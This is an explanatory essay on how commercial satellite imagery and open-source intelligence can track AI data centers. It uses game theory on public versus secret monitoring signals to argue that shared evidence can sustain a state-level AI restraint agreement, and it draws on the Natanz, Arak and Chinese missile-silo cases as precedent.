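# Commercial satellite imagery and open-source intelligence as shared public signals on AI infrastructure

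## What analysts outside government can see

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is analysis that uses only information anyone may lawfully obtain or buy. Its sources include news reports, building permits, power companies' filings, trade records, press releases and commercial satellite imagery, which is pictures of the Earth sold by companies. Researchers outside government have long used these sources to watch nuclear and missile sites. Since 2025, some of them have applied the same methods to large AI data centers, the buildings full of specialized computers on which companies train and run AI models. This work might let rival governments use the same evidence about each other's AI programs, whereas today each relies mostly on secrets it cannot show.

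Those secrets come from what arms control treaties call national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence of its own that a state uses to check on other states. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, a 2019 overview by Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, recounts that Cold War agreements forbade the parties to interfere with these means and deliberately left the term undefined, which gave the parties some latitude about methods. In 2013 the physicists Christopher Stubbs and Sidney Drell coined a matching term, "public technical means", for the tools of analysts outside government.

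Ulrich and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which is gathering evidence, from verification, which is judging whether a party has kept an agreement. They think outsiders can help with monitoring, but that verification stays with the states that signed. They also point out that because outside work contains nothing classified, a government can share it with allies and even adversaries.

### Kinds of image

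Most outside analysts work with optical satellite images, which record reflected visible and near-infrared sunlight and look like photographs taken from above. Satellites need daylight and a clear sky to capture them.

A radar satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud and smoke. Its images take more practice to read than photographs.

Thermal infrared sensors measure heat, which could reveal whether equipment in a finished building is switched on. An optical image looks much the same either way. Thermal imagery is the newest commercial satellite product to reach a useful resolution. SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite, whose pixels are 3.5 meters wide, on March 30, 2026, and the *SatVu* page in UP42's online image store uses a data center in Abilene, Texas, as its sample. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026),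 a marketing piece for investors that uses a bitcoin mine as its example, claims that heat from chillers and substations will show which parts of a site are running, sometimes weeks before the owner announces it.

Heat may also be an unreliable sign of a data center. An earlier study suggested that data centers warm the land around them by about 2 °C on average, as far as 10 kilometers away. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a later study that followed 12 data centers near Tokyo through 13 years of thermal satellite images. Waste heat from the servers barely warmed the surface at night. During the day, the ground was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after a data center opened, because its roof reflects more sunlight than the fields it replaced. An analyst looking for warm patches on a coarse heat map would probably miss these sites.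 Heat is useful when the image is sharp enough to show the cooling equipment itself.

### Resolution and timing

Spatial resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 bands of light, four at 10 meters and the rest at 20 or 60 (European Space Agency [ESA], 2014). A 10-meter pixel covers as much ground as about 1,100 pixels of a 30-centimeter image.

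Image resolution determines what an analyst can identify. At 10 meters, an analyst can see cleared land and large new roofs, which is enough to date the start of construction and follow its progress. At 50 centimeters, an analyst can identify substations, rows of generators and the larger cooling towers, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 guide from the Federation of American Scientists. Counting the small fans on a single cooling unit takes 30 centimeters or better. For comparison, the cooling tower fans at a Google site in Omaha are 5.5 meters across, which is about half the width of one Sentinel-2 pixel, or 18 pixels at 30 centimeters. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that an analyst can estimate how much power the computers draw. Epoch AI's public map of AI data centers relies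 largely on such counts.

How often a satellite passes also matters. ESA's *SENTINEL-2 MISSION GUIDE* gives a revisit time of five days at the equator and two to three at middle latitudes, if clouds allow. The American company Planet photographs nearly all land nearly every day at a resolution of 3 meters. According to NASA, which buys some of Planet's data, the company's SkySat satellites can return to a place several times a day at 50 centimeters. Planet plans 30-centimeter images from the next generation of its Pelican satellites. Vantor, an American company formerly called Maxar, advertises ten satellites that can pass over the same spot up to 15 times a day.

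These figures describe what the satellites could do at a single chosen site. Vantor's daily capacity at 30 centimeters is about 3.5 million square kilometers, somewhat over 2 percent of the world's land. So a sharp, recent image of a particular field in Texas or Inner Mongolia usually exists because someone ordered it, which is called tasking. The alternative is the company's archive of existing images. NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026) dates the start of Vantor's archive to 1999. Analysts can use an archive to see a site as it was before anyone had a reason to look at it.

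### What it costs

Sentinel-2 belongs to the EU's Copernicus program, which offers nearly all its data free to any citizen or organization in the world. Sharper imagery generally costs money. The commercial rates in the table are from June 2026 and come from the reseller SkyWatch's price pages for Airbus, Planet, ICEYE (a radar company) and Vantor.

| Supplier and satellite | Kind | Resolution | Archive, per km² | New image, per km² |
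| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copernicus Sentinel-2 | optical | 10 m | free | fixed schedule, free |
| Airbus SPOT | optical | 1.5 m | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| Planet SkySat, Pelican | optical | 50 cm | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| Airbus Pléiades | optical | 50 cm | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Vantor | optical | 30 cm | $19.00 | $29.00 |
| Airbus Pléiades Neo | optical | 30 cm | $22.50 | $32.50 |
| ICEYE Spot Fine | radar | 50 cm | $27.69 | $63.38 |
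| Airbus TerraSAR-X, sharpest mode | radar | 25 cm | $206.93 | $413.85 |

The minimum order often affects the price of an image more than the rate per square kilometer does. SkyWatch sells fresh Pléiades Neo images at $32.50 per square kilometer with a minimum of 5 square kilometers, so the smallest order costs about $160. LandInfo, another reseller, charged the same rate in January 2026 but had a minimum of 100 square kilometers, which comes to $3,250. LandInfo also adds 80 percent for recent or new 30-centimeter Vantor images of certain high-demand places and gives educational buyers 30 to 50 percent off. SkyFi's *Buy Satellite & Geospatial Data* lists prices starting at $15 for an archive image and $200 for a new one.

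The Federation of American Scientists calls recent high-resolution imagery "often prohibitively expensive". That seems overstated for a single image, at least from the cheaper resellers, but it is about right for regular monitoring. One new 5-square-kilometer Pléiades Neo image a month costs roughly $1,950 a year for one site and close to $100,000 for fifty, not including analysts' pay. A government could easily afford to monitor fifty sites, but many campaign groups could not.

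### What an AI data center looks like from above

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings, less than about 10 kilometers apart, that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The hardware is mostly graphics processors from Nvidia or chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The sites in Epoch AI's database range from under 50 megawatts, enough power for a small city like Albany, New York, to over 1,000 megawatts, enough for San Diego.

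Governments care about AI data centers because AI companies need enormous numbers of chips to train and serve their strongest models, and because governments now treat AI as a source of economic growth and military strength. Computing capacity is also probably the easiest part of a rival's AI program to measure from outside. A hundred thousand chips need a building, a power supply and cooling, whereas a person can carry a better training method in their head. Analysts have few countries to watch, because power needs alone limit how many can host several gigawatt-sized sites. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that 30 gigawatts of data centers would draw power equal to about 5 percent of the average load on the American grid and 2.5 percent of China's, but 90 percent of Britain's.

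On the ground, Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on three features in combination to tell a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, mostly diesel, in a row along the walls. They look like the cooling units but have no fans.
- A substation, where power arrives from the grid. In the United States this is typically an open gray lot with boxes and cables on it.

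A building of the same size with truck bays along its sides and none of this equipment is most likely a warehouse. But these rules have exceptions. Substations are often indoors in China, and they can be in the Gulf too, partly because of the heat. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans on the outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Construction is the easiest phase to track because it visibly changes a large area. Builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up steel, close the roof and then install the cooling and electrical equipment, and each stage shows in an ordinary optical image. The Federation of American Scientists notes that once a site is operating, there may be little to see except parked vehicles, which show only that staff are there.

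Optical satellites cannot see through a data center's roof. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI and computing power, argued in late 2024 that imagery is of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type or their electricity consumption from it. The Federation of American Scientists cites their argument and concedes that the chips are invisible, but claims only that images can confirm what stands on the site and support broad estimates of capacity. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since nearly everyone who does this work combines images with documents. In the United States, for example, a company normally needs an air quality permit for diesel generators, and the permit states their number and size.

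### Who does this work, and who can read it

Research institutes publish the most detailed work. For nuclear sites, these include the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California and 38 North, which covers North Korea. For AI, Epoch AI has the largest role so far. Journalists often use satellite images as illustration, but they also find sites. The *New York Times* first alerted Epoch AI to a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi.

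Local campaigners have begun to learn these methods. In February 2026 the Center for Progressive Reform (2026), an American advocacy and research group, ran a webinar with the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network on monitoring data centers from space. It taught people to retrieve 10-meter Sentinel-2 images, which it recommended because they are free and frequently updated. These campaigners want to know what a company is doing to their water and air and have no particular interest in relations between the United States and China, but their findings add to the same public evidence.

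Other analysts sell what they find. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a model of the data center industry that draws on satellite images. SynMax, which watches industrial sites by satellite and drone, has written about the Abilene campus, where the data center company Crusoe is building for OpenAI. Drone images showed heat across all the cooling equipment of the first two units, which is good evidence that the equipment was on and under load. SynMax called this "definitive evidence" of AI work running on a specific model of Nvidia chip, but the heat cannot identify the chip or the work.

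All of this counts as open-source intelligence because anyone may buy a subscription, but not all of it is equally public. Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) offers its data as a free download that anyone may copy and redistribute with credit, while SemiAnalysis provides its model only to customers. Licenses also restrict the use of satellite images. LandInfo's default license for Vantor images covers a single user for internal purposes, and Ulrich and colleagues warn that licensing terms can stop a research group from publishing an image it has paid for.

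If officials in Washington and Beijing both subscribe to the same paid report on a large data center, each side has the evidence, but neither can be sure that the other has it or easily cite it in a negotiation. A free dataset removes that obstacle because either side can open it and assume that the other has too. They may still distrust the people who compiled it, or draw different conclusions from the same image of a row of cooling fans. The supply of satellite images behind the dataset can also stop, as it did for much of the Middle East in 2026.

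## Why a shared signal supports cooperation better than secret intelligence

Much of the theory about shared and secret evidence comes from economists' work on cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep output low and prices high. Each firm can earn more by secretly breaking the agreement while the others keep it, and no court will enforce it. Two states that agreed to limit their AI data centers would be in a similar position. Each would comply only if cheating would bring larger losses later than gains now, which depends on whether the other state would notice and respond.

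*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price could mean that someone cheated or only that demand was weak. The firms hold output down as long as the price stays above a threshold. When it drops below, they compete for a while and then go back to cooperating. Economists call this imperfect monitoring, because the partners observe each other's conduct only through evidence that sometimes indicates a violation that didn't happen (a false alarm) or fails to reveal one that did (a missed detection).

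The market price is a public signal, since every firm sees it and knows that the others see it too. Other cartels lack such a signal, including those whose firms give secret discounts, which Kandori and Matsushima (1998) studied in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*. A firm in such a cartel cannot see its rivals' discounts and can judge them only from its own sales. Those sales are a private signal, meaning evidence about others' conduct that only one party sees. In the survey *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori (2001) attributes the difficulty of the private case to the players' lack of common information.

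A free map of a rival's data centers is much closer to a public signal than a spy agency's report on them, which is a private signal.

### Two states and one shared alarm

In a small example, two states each choose every year whether to restrain their AI programs or race. The table gives the payoffs for each year, with state A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
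| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A state scores one point more by racing than by showing restraint, whatever its rival does, so two states that met only once would both race and score zero. States that meet every year can do better, because each can threaten to start racing if the other cheats.

Both states observe a public alarm but can't directly see each other's actions. The alarm sounds with probability *p* in a year when both restrain and with a higher probability *q* in a year when one of them races, so *p* is the false alarm rate and 1 − *q* is the missed detection rate. Both states restrain until the alarm first sounds and then race forever, a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger. Each state values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, called its discount factor. A patient state has a *d* close to 1.

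Let *V* be the value of cooperation to each state, scaled so that receiving 2 every year forever is worth 2. A state that restrains gets 2 this year and, if the alarm stays quiet, faces the same situation next year:

*V* = 2(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *p*)*V*, which gives *V* = 2(1 − *d*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *p*)).

A state that races this year gets 3 instead of 2, but has a smaller chance of reaching next year with cooperation intact. Its value is 3(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *q*)*V*. Restraint is the better choice if *V* is at least that large. Substituting for *V* and rearranging gives

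*d* ≥ 1 / (1 + 2*q* − 3*p*).

*Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2005) uses the same payoffs and reaches the same condition, written in terms of the chance of a good signal instead of the chance of an alarm.

Suppose the false alarm rate is 10 percent a year. If the alarm has a 60 percent chance each year of detecting a racing state, restraint holds for any discount factor above about 0.53, so even fairly impatient states can cooperate. If the chance is 30 percent, the states need a discount factor of about 0.77. At 15 percent, cooperation fails however patient they are, because even a very patient state gains nothing by restraining. If it restrains, it collects 2 a year for an average of ten years before a false alarm, or 20 in all. If it races, it collects 3 a year for an average of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, years before it is detected,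 which also comes to 20.

The alarm in this last case is 50 percent more likely to sound when someone races, but that information is too weak to outweigh the temptation. *Topics in Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives a general version of this limit that covers both private and public signals. In any equilibrium, the gain from cheating cannot exceed the square root of the product of three quantities: *d*/(1 − *d*), the variance of payoffs, and a measure of how far cheating shifts the odds of each signal. In the example, that measure is (*q* − *p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)). It is 2.8 when the alarm catches 60 percent of violations, 0.44 at 30 percent and 0.03 at 15 percent.

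### What false alarms cost

Neither state cheats in this equilibrium, but a false alarm eventually occurs, and both states then race forever. At a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent false alarm rate, the value of cooperation falls from 2 to about 1.05. Raising the detection rate *q* makes cheating less attractive but does not recover this loss, because *q* does not appear in the formula for *V*. Halving the false alarm rate *p* to 5 percent raises the value to about 1.38. False alarms also weaken the condition for restraint more than missed detections do, because *p* has a coefficient of 3 in that condition and *q* has a coefficient of 2.

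The grim trigger works less well when states are more patient. At a discount factor of 0.99, cooperation is worth only about 0.18, because a patient state cares mostly about the distant future, and by then a false alarm will almost certainly have ended cooperation. Mailath and Morris point out that payoffs go to zero as the players become more patient, and that only more forgiving strategies can do well.

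In Green and Porter's cartel model, firms return to cooperation after a price war. The two states can likewise race for a fixed number of years after an alarm and then resume restraint. The racing period has to be long enough to deter cheating, but it can be shorter if the alarm is more accurate. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

| Chance of detecting a race | Smallest discount factor, grim trigger | Shortest pause that deters | Value of cooperation with that pause |
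| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.53 | 2 years | 1.71 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 5 years | 1.46 |
| 15% | none works | none works | 0 |

No choice of pause gets the value above 1.8 in the first row or 1.5 in the second, because a single alarm does not show who raced, so the innocent state suffers as much as the guilty one. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows when players can do better. Roughly, if cheating by one player produces a different pattern of public evidence from cheating by another, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone. They can then punish the player who probably cheated without destroying the gains of both.

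Satellite imagery makes it easy to tell American construction in Texas from Chinese construction in Inner Mongolia. A data center in a third country is harder to attribute, because its owner and its users may come from different places.

### The same alarm, kept secret

Now suppose each state has its own intelligence service instead of a shared alarm. The service raises an alarm about the rival with probability 0.1 if the rival restrains and 0.6 if it races, so it is as accurate as the better public alarm above. The two services err independently, and neither state sees the other's alarms. Each state plans to restrain until its own alarm sounds and then to race forever.

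Suppose A's service raises an alarm in the first year. A expected B to restrain, because that was the plan and B had every reason to follow it, so A concludes that the alarm is an error. Because A itself restrained, it also knows there is a 90 percent chance that B saw no alarm and will keep restraining next year. The plan now requires A to race permanently, but A may not want to.

At a discount factor of 0.9, punishing B by racing forever is worth nothing to A if B has already stopped restraining. If B is still restraining, it is worth only about 0.47, because B's own intelligence service soon detects the racing. Given the 90 percent chance that B is still restraining, punishing is worth about 0.42 on average. Ignoring this one alarm and otherwise sticking to the plan is worth about 0.83 if B is still restraining and about −0.16 if not, or 0.73 on average. So A does better by ignoring the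 alarm. Even after a second alarm in a row, ignoring it would be worth 0.38 and punishing 0.25.

B can make the same calculation. If A will dismiss its own alarms as false, B can race with little fear of the consequences, and A knows that it could do the same. The threat that held the agreement together is gone, even though both states have exactly the evidence that would have been enough if they had shared it. A public alarm avoids this problem. A may well believe that the alarm is false, but it knows that B heard it too and is about to race, and A loses a point a year if it holds back while B races.

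Wolitzky proves a sharper result for a two-period version of the game. The first period has the payoffs used here. The second represents the rest of the relationship, and the players get 3 each if they both choose a good future, 1 each if they both choose a bad one, and nothing if their choices don't match. If their signals have independent errors, both players race in the first period of every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player always has a single best choice. This holds for any error rate above zero, even one in a million, because players who expect each other to cooperate give cheating a probability of zero and so consider any error more likely. If the signals are highly correlated as well as accurate, cooperation survives.

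This result means that better spying alone does not solve the problem. However, it assumes fully independent errors, which is extreme. Two agencies that watch each other's countries through different satellites and informants come fairly close to this, but real governments also learn about each other from trade, leaks and public statements, so some of what they know overlaps.

### How cooperation can survive secret evidence

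The states could tell each other what they saw. Kandori and Matsushima constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily announce their private observations, and showed that these announcements can restore much of the cooperation that public signals allow. Compte reached similar results with public messages in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (1998).

States may not report their secret intelligence honestly. A state has a reason to hide evidence of a violation if it expects to suffer from a breakdown in cooperation, and to invent evidence if it would gain from punishing its rival. Compte found that when signals contain errors, giving players an incentive to be honest can lose some of the gains from cooperation. Players can reduce this loss by withholding their observations for several periods and then revealing them together. Compte's version of the folk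 theorem needs at least three players, so it does not cover a rivalry between only two states.

These models also leave out the problem that a government making an accusation based on secret sources often cannot reveal its evidence. A rival told only that "our intelligence shows you are building a second site" can deny it without risk. If the accuser can instead give coordinates that anyone may photograph, lying becomes riskier for both sides. Open sources may therefore be useful even when the discovery came from a secret source, because they let the other side check the accusation.

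*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) proves that patient players with sufficiently accurate private signals can also sustain cooperation without announcements, even when the errors in their signals are independent. It uses strategies that make each player's best choice independent of its beliefs about the other. In the example, a restraining state that sees an alarm switches to racing with probability 2/9 and otherwise keeps restraining. A racing state that sees no alarm that year returns to restraint with the same probability. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state facing such a rival gains exactly as much from racing for a year as it expects to lose from the higher risk of retaliation. Because it is indifferent between racing and restraint, it is willing to restrain and to carry out its own punishments with probability 2/9.

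Cooperation is then worth 1.8 to each state, which is also the most it can be worth with a single shared alarm and fixed pauses. So states can still cooperate when their evidence is secret, and secrecy does not always make cooperation less valuable.

The strategy's weakness is that each state must punish at random, at a precise rate, in response to an alarm it believes to be false, and gains nothing by doing so. Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable. A government with even a slight reason to prefer one choice, such as an upcoming election or a tight budget, would presumably act on that reason instead of the alarm. It's also hard to imagine a cabinet deciding at random whether to abandon a treaty. With a public signal, governments can use a much simpler rule that each has a clear reason to follow when the time comes.

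### Why "available to all" is not common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Economists usually use "public signal" to mean one whose content is common knowledge. A dataset that anyone can download meets only a weaker condition, that all parties could know what it contains.

Governments may not have looked at the information available to them. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2003) studied games in which a player can pay to observe others perfectly, but nobody else can see whether the player paid. This makes it hard to give players an incentive to monitor one another, because a player who expects the others to cooperate is tempted to save the money. They showed that cooperation can still survive in many such games when the cost of observation is low enough. Their second paper (2004) proved that sufficiently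 patient players can cooperate whatever the cost. A free map of AI infrastructure makes observation cheaper, but a government still needs analysts to read it, and its rival cannot see whether they do.

The parties may also look at the same image and disagree, for instance about how much computing power a row of cooling fans implies. Mailath and Morris analyzed this situation, which they call almost-public monitoring. The players nearly always read the signal the same way, and each knows this, but there is a small chance that their readings differ. That small chance does little harm to some strategies, but for others any chance of disagreement is enough to break the equilibrium.

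The grim trigger can be one of the fragile strategies. Suppose that the alarm sounds more often when both states race than when only one does. A reads an ambiguous image as a violation and starts racing, but its readings then stay quiet for years. A would expect more alarms if B were racing too, so it comes to suspect that B saw no violation in the first image and is still restraining. At some point A would rather return to restraint than keep punishing B.

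A "two strikes" rule, under which the states forgive the first alarm and race after the second, always fails in this setting. When A counts its first alarm after many quiet years, B has probably already counted one, because it read at least one earlier image differently. A then expects B to treat the new alarm as the second strike and start racing, so A has no reason to wait.

Mailath and Morris found that strategies with bounded recall survive when players read a shared signal slightly differently. These strategies depend only on the last few signals, so two players who disagree about one image soon coordinate again. In games with sufficiently varied private readings, they are essentially the only strategies that survive. For an agreement on AI data centers, this suggests tying each side's response to recent images and letting old disputes lapse. An accord would be much more fragile if a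 contested image from five years ago still determined what each side does today.

Common knowledge is also a matter of degree. Mailath and Morris use a measure from the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, who call an event "*p*-evident" if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*. (This *p* is unrelated to false alarms.) A large new campus on the front page of a major newspaper is close to 1-evident among governments. A revised power estimate in one row of a spreadsheet is probably far from it, though both are equally free to read. Governments can narrow the gap by citing a dataset in talks, naming it in an agreement, or arranging for all parties to receive the same images.

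### The risk of relying too much on a public signal

People give a shared signal extra weight because they know that others will, which makes the signal useful but also creates a drawback. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) analyzes this with a model in which many people each choose an action. Each person wants their action to fit the true state of the world and to be close to what everyone else does, with a weight *r*, between 0 and 1, on matching others. Everyone sees one public signal, and each person also has a private signal with independent errors.

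Precision in this model is 1 divided by the variance of a signal's error. If the public and private signals are equally precise, a person who cares only about the truth gives each a weight of one half. Someone trying to guess what others believe should give the public signal more weight, because everyone sees it. The best guess of the average belief puts three quarters of the weight on the public signal, and the best guess of the average guess about that belief puts seven eighths. When *r* is 0.75, people give the public signal 80 percent of the weight in their actions. Any error in the public signal therefore moves everyone in the same direction, and much of their private information goes unused.

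Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public signal leaves people further from the truth on average when the ratio of public to private precision is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*).

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the condition almost never holds. The expression peaks at 1/8, when *r* = 0.75, so improving the public signal can do harm only if it is less than an eighth as precise as a private one. The debate was about central banks, which spend far more on economic data than any private forecaster, and Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that their information was that much worse. If the two signals are equally precise, people do better with the public one than without it.

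Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply under the same title, with two reservations. First, a public signal is better than none only if its precision exceeds 2*r* − 1 times that of the private signals. This threshold is high when people care mostly about matching each other. At *r* = 0.95, it is 90 percent of the private signals' precision. Second, the original model assumes independent errors. If the public and private signals share a mistake, such as a flawed conventional wisdom, a more precise public signal may do worse than a less precise one with independent errors.

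Svensson's defense seems weaker for satellite imagery than for central banking, where the central bank is the best-informed party in its market. In the AI case, the public signal comes from small research groups, and the private signals come from intelligence agencies with far larger budgets. If a public estimate's typical error is three times an agency's, it has one ninth of the precision, which is below the threshold of an eighth. The second reservation matters too, because if agencies on both sides start from the same public map and adjust it with their own sources, they will inherit its mistakes.

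Morris and Shin's model, however, measures only how close people's actions are to the truth and gives no credit for coordinating, which is much of the benefit in the game between the two states. A shared false alarm followed by a two-year pause hurts both states, but they enter and leave the pause together. With independent private errors, one state would punish a rival that has no idea why. The danger Morris and Shin describe is a good reason to publish error ranges and correct mistakes quickly, but it doesn't seem a good reason to keep the evidence secret.

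### Four questions to ask of an open source

Whether a source could support cooperation between rival states depends first on whether its signal tracks the conduct they have agreed to limit. In the example, the gap between *p* and *q* measures how well it does. An image might show the size of a building almost perfectly and still be useless for an agreement about what kind of AI model the owner trains inside, because the building would look the same in either case. Then *q* equals *p*, and the signal can't support cooperation however patient the states are.

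Evidence that reveals one side's conduct more than the other's may be as harmful as secrecy. If it reveals B's conduct but not A's, A gains a point a year by racing and B never learns of it. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to hold back. For an agreement between the United States and China, the relevant measure is probably how well outsiders can see the less visible country.

The two sides need to interpret a shared signal the same way most of the time, and to expect that they will. Some disagreement is tolerable if each side's response depends on recent evidence. A method that analysts in both countries can repeat from the same images should help them agree, whoever publishes the result.

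Whether the signal will stay available affects behavior long before any image disappears. Suppose both states know that the public alarm will shut down permanently in ten years and that they will have no other evidence about each other. Both will race after the shutdown, so an alarm in the final year before it would change nothing. Both therefore race in that year too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present.

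An uncertain shutdown is less destructive, but a yearly risk of losing the signal has the same effect as impatience. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an alarm that catches 30 percent of violations, the grim trigger strategy sustains cooperation at a 14 percent yearly risk of permanent loss but fails at 15 percent. If the alarm catches 60 percent, the strategy works up to a yearly risk of about 41 percent.

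## Nuclear sites: findings, confirmations and mistakes

Researchers outside government have published satellite images of suspected nuclear sites for more than twenty years. Inspectors, governments or later images have since established what was at several of those sites. This record gives some idea of what outside analysts get right and what they tend to get wrong. It can't give a true rate of missed detections, because any sites that everyone missed are still unknown.

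### Natanz and Arak

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, held a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear sites in Iran, near Natanz and Arak. Its fuller account that December, *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), gave directions that anyone with a map could follow. It placed the Natanz site by a village on the old highway from Kashan, with two halls of about 2.5 hectares each, 8 meters underground. The group said officials were presenting this nuclear fuel plant as a desert reclamation project. The Arak site stood on a riverbank beside another highway and would make heavy water, which is used in a type of reactor well suited to producing plutonium for weapons.

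The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used the exiles' information to find both places. It bought satellite images of them from DigitalGlobe, a forerunner of today's Vantor, and released the images in December 2002. It recognized a heavy water plant at Arak from the layout. "It's very similar to other heavy water plants," Corey Hinderstein of the institute told CNN (2002).

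The institute disagreed with the exiles about Natanz. It thought the site was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant and judged from the buildings that Iran would probably enrich uranium there with gas centrifuges, which spin fast to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The institute also used confidential sources, so a reader with the same images could not have repeated all of its reasoning.

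American officials backed the reading on CNN, but the Arms Control Association reported that Washington would wait for a visit by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, before deciding what to do. The agency had planned to go in October but did not visit until February 21, 2003. By then Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, had acknowledged the Natanz plant in a televised speech, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records that Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz during the visit, one of them planned for over 50,000 centrifuges. Iran also confirmed the heavy water plant at Arak. The institute had been right about both sites, and confirmation took about ten weeks.

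The exiles may not have found the sites themselves. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), Jeffrey Lewis argued that American intelligence already knew about the sites and gave their coordinates to the IAEA in mid-2002, and that someone leaked the information to the exiles at about the same time. The trade journalist Mark Hibbs had reported the tip to the IAEA in December 2002, but Lewis inferred the leak. If he is right, the episode is weak evidence that outsiders can find a hidden site unaided, but better evidence that they can check and even correct an accusation that began with a secret source, since the institute understood the purpose of Natanz better than the exiles did.

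The images could not show whether Iran had broken any rules. Its agreement with the IAEA required it to provide details of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, and did not cover heavy water plants. The violations that the agency reported in June 2003 mostly involved about 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium, in three chemical forms, that Iran had imported in 1991 and never declared. Satellites would not have detected this import, which the agency established by repeatedly questioning the supplier country.

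The institute also suspected that Iran was building a reactor to use the heavy water, but could not find one because construction had not started. In May 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to build such a reactor at Arak, starting in 2004.

### Three fields of missile silos

The analysts who found China's new missile silos in 2021 knew what a new Chinese silo looked like during construction, thanks to Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, but they had no public tip-off about where to look. His colleague Korda (2026) describes in *Eyes in the Sky* how Kristensen used a short clip from Chinese state television to locate a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometers near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia. The army was building silos there under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter.

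The Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* describes a cheap way to monitor a site like Jilantai. The federation's analysts looked for new structures in free Sentinel images, then examined them in sharper images from Maxar. They connected the shelters at Jilantai to silos because silo parts lay in the open beside some of the shelters.

The first large field became public that June. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) reported that Decker Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute in California, had found 120 construction sites with the same shelters in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. The sites were about 3 kilometers apart and spread across some 700 square miles. Images taken before the shelters went up showed round excavations at a few sites. Trenches, presumably for cables, connected each possible launch control center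 to ten sites.

Eveleth used Planet's near-daily images. Lewis and Eveleth thought that nobody could have found and mapped the field with high-resolution images alone, because each one covers only about 30 square miles. It would also be expensive. Covering the entire field once with 30-centimeter archive images would cost about $34,000 at SkyWatch's 2026 rate, and the buyer would first have to know where the field was.

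Korda then searched the deserts of Xinjiang for the same domes and found a second field near Hami. WTOP's *China appears to be expanding its nuclear capabilities, new report says* (2021) reported that it would probably have 110 silos when finished. In August an institute at the US Air Force's Air University reported a third field near Ordos. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* gives the dates and early counts.

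| Silo field | Who published it | Date in 2021 | Silos reported at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yumen, Gansu | Middlebury Institute | June 30 | 119 or 120 |
| Hami, Xinjiang | Federation of American Scientists | July 26 | 110 |
| Ordos, Inner Mongolia | Air University | August 12 | at least 29 |

Korda now puts the total for the three fields at 320, more than twice the number of silos that Russia operates.

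### Silos or wind turbines?

Kristensen and Korda (2021) mention in passing that some people suggested the sites were for wind turbines. The suggestion had some basis, because Gansu has some of the largest wind farms in the world, and a wind farm under construction also looks like a regular pattern of cleared plots joined by new roads.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, published that November, tested the idea. Its analysts found sites elsewhere in China with a similar pattern but much shorter spacing, and sharper images showed that those were turbines. The structures there were much smaller than the domes and looked very different. The analysts found no other group of inflatable domes on this scale in China.

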